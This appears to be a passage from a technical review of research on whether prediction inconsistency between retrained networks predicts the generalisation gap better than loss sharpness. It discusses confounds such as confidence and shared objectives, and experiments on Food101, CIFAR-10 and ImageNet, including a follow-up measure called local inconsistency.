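Inconsistency predicted the generalisation gap better than both ordinary sharpness measures in all ten cases, usually by a wide margin. SAM reduced both sharpness and the gap, as intended, but penalising inconsistency often reduced the gap while leaving sharpness fairly high. In the experiment with a transformer on food data, networks trained with the penalty alone were sharper than the SAM networks but had a much smaller gap. Johnson and Zhang take this as a sign that inconsistency has a stronger, perhaps more essential, connection with the gap than sharpness does.

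Inconsistency had a clear advantage in this comparison, because it was measured on new, unlabelled examples while sharpness was measured on the training data. To compensate, the paper also measured sharpness on labelled examples held out from training, as the last two columns show. There, the largest eigenvalue did slightly better than inconsistency on CIFAR-10, and both sharpness measures did better on car models. Averaged over all ten cases, using the held-out data removed about 43% of inconsistency's lead over 1-sharpness. So a good part of that lead may come from the data used for the measurement rather than from the quantity measured. Someone with held-out labels could, though, just measure the test loss.

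### What else could explain the result

The number of networks overstates the amount of evidence. Networks trained with the same objective tend to have similar gaps, and when one is left out, the prediction still uses three others trained with that objective. Each case is therefore closer to a comparison of four or six training methods than of 16 or 24 independent networks. With so few methods, a measure can do well by putting them in roughly the right order. The order came out well in ten cases with very different networks, which is reassuring, but these aren't ten independent tests because the cases share the same few objectives.

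The objectives also directly change the quantities being compared, since co-distillation is designed to lower inconsistency and SAM to lower sharpness. If co-distillation also improves generalisation for another reason, such as each network learning from its partner's softer labels, inconsistency will predict the gap without affecting it. The same applies to sharpness under SAM. The earlier experiments avoid this problem because they varied ordinary hyperparameters, but they include no sharpness measurements.

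Confidence may be a more serious problem, because it affects the gap, inconsistency and sharpness all at once. Suppose two networks for a two-class task always give their chosen label a probability of 99%. They make no training errors, each gets 10% of the test examples wrong, and they disagree on 10%. The gap in cross-entropy is 0.46 and inconsistency is 0.45. Now halve all their raw scores, which lowers their confidence to 91% without changing a single label:

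| | Confidence 99% | Confidence 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 10% | 10% |
| Disagreement | 10% | 10% |
| Gap in cross-entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Inconsistency | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Curvature of the training loss in the scores | 0.010 | 0.083 |

The generalisation gap and inconsistency both fall while curvature rises eightfold. Johnson and Zhang found the same pattern in the food transformer case, but here the classifiers are no better than before. Co-distillation probably makes networks less confident, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that it improved calibration. Some of inconsistency's advantage over sharpness as a predictor could therefore reflect confidence.

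But confidence can't explain all the evidence for inconsistency. In the earlier experiments, inconsistency also predicted test error minus training error, with a τ of 0.57 on CIFAR-10, 0.77 on CIFAR-100 and 0.91 on ImageNet. This gap depends only on labels, not on confidence. Repeating the ten comparisons with the gap in error and with adaptive sharpness at matched training loss would show how much of inconsistency's advantage over sharpness remains.

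The ten comparisons also did not include the disagreement rate. They support the claim that inconsistency predicts the gap in loss better than two measures of sharpness do. Given the correlations on CIFAR-10, disagreement would probably have predicted the gap nearly as well as inconsistency for confident networks. However, this is an inference from other experiments, and it is doubtful for ImageNet.

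Cost also matters when choosing a measure. Inconsistency requires training several networks, while sharpness requires only one.

### Lower inconsistency and lower test error

Johnson and Zhang also checked test error, because a smaller gap is of little use if training error rises by as much as the gap falls. They trained 18-layer networks on Food101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes, and tried several ways of making the networks' predictions more consistent.

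| Training method | Test error | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 17.1% | 0.30 |
| Ensemble of two standard networks | 15.0% | 0.14 |
| Ensemble of two networks trained with the penalty | 14.1% | 0.10 |

Averaging two networks cancels part of what is specific to each seed, so ensembles should be more consistent than single networks. Johnson and Zhang presume that this is also why ensembles generalise better. The results fit that view but don't establish it, because averaging also corrects individual mistakes, and the two effects are hard to separate.

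Distillation gave similar results with three kinds of teacher. The next table lists the teachers in order of increasing knowledge, and each cell shows the student's test error followed by its inconsistency.

| Where the penalty applied | 18-layer teachers | 50-layer teachers | Pretrained teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 15.7%, 0.19 | 15.0%, 0.21 | 14.6%, 0.22 |
| Student only | 15.0%, 0.14 | 14.3%, 0.15 | 13.9%, 0.14 |
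| Student and teacher | 14.4%, 0.10 | 13.6%, 0.12 | 13.1%, 0.08 |

Test error and inconsistency fell together for each kind of teacher, but not across teachers. In the first row, better teachers lowered the error from 15.7% to 14.6% while inconsistency rose slightly, so ranking the three teachers by inconsistency would have put them in the wrong order. Johnson and Zhang conjecture that external knowledge from the teacher changes I, the term they can't measure.

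The most useful experiment for comparing consistency with flatness encouraged both in the same network. Johnson and Zhang fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, EfficientNet-B4, on Food101. Averaged over six networks, the error was 6.00% with SAM alone and 5.77% with SAM and the inconsistency penalty. The standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training with the penalty takes twice as much computation, but doubling the number of SAM steps didn't help. The penalty therefore gave a small gain that more SAM training did not. The previous best error was 7.02%, from an even larger network, and most of the improvement over it came from better basic settings.

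With 4,000 labelled and 41,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the penalty also reduced the error of an existing method from 4.33% to 3.95%.

### A measure between the two

No independent group appears to have repeated the ten comparisons. The closest follow-up is by Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, who wanted a measure that needs neither labels nor several runs. Their "local inconsistency" asks how far a network's predictions can move when its weights change slightly:

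$$S_\rho=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}\big(f(x;w)\,\|\,f(x;w+\delta)\big),$$

where f(x; w) is the network's output probabilities for example x and δ is a change in the weights w. This has the form of worst-case sharpness, but with the change in predictions in place of the rise in loss. For small radii it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights.

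Researchers trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with various settings and measured how well disagreement and sharpness each ranked the networks by generalisation gap (test error minus training error).

| Network | Local inconsistency | Trace of the Hessian | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 6-layer network | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| WideResNet, varied augmentation and weight decay | 0.37 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

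For the small network, the choice of measure made no difference. For the WideResNet, the Hessian measures predicted the generalisation gap only within groups of similar settings, as Andriushchenko and colleagues had found, while local inconsistency correlated modestly with the gap across all settings.

This supports the idea that changes in predictions are more informative than changes in training loss. However, Kim, Kim and Lee estimated local inconsistency on separate, unlabelled pictures, which may account for part of its advantage, as new pictures seem to in Johnson and Zhang's comparison. Near a perfect fit, the Fisher matrix on the training data is almost the same as the Hessian, so the two kinds of measure should nearly coincide on that data.

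It is also uncertain how closely local inconsistency relates to disagreement between retrained networks. Kim, Kim and Lee show that it is approximately proportional to Johnson and Zhang's inconsistency, assuming that retrained networks scatter equally in all directions around a single point in weight space. This assumption is doubtful for networks trained from scratch, because different seeds usually lead to different basins.

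As a training penalty, local inconsistency performs about as well as SAM when all the data have labels. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network had an error of 22.7% with SGD, 21.8% with SAM and 21.4% with the penalty. The penalty's advantage over SAM was larger when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the error was 22.5% with SGD, 20.0% with SAM and 15.1% with the penalty, which also used the unlabelled images.
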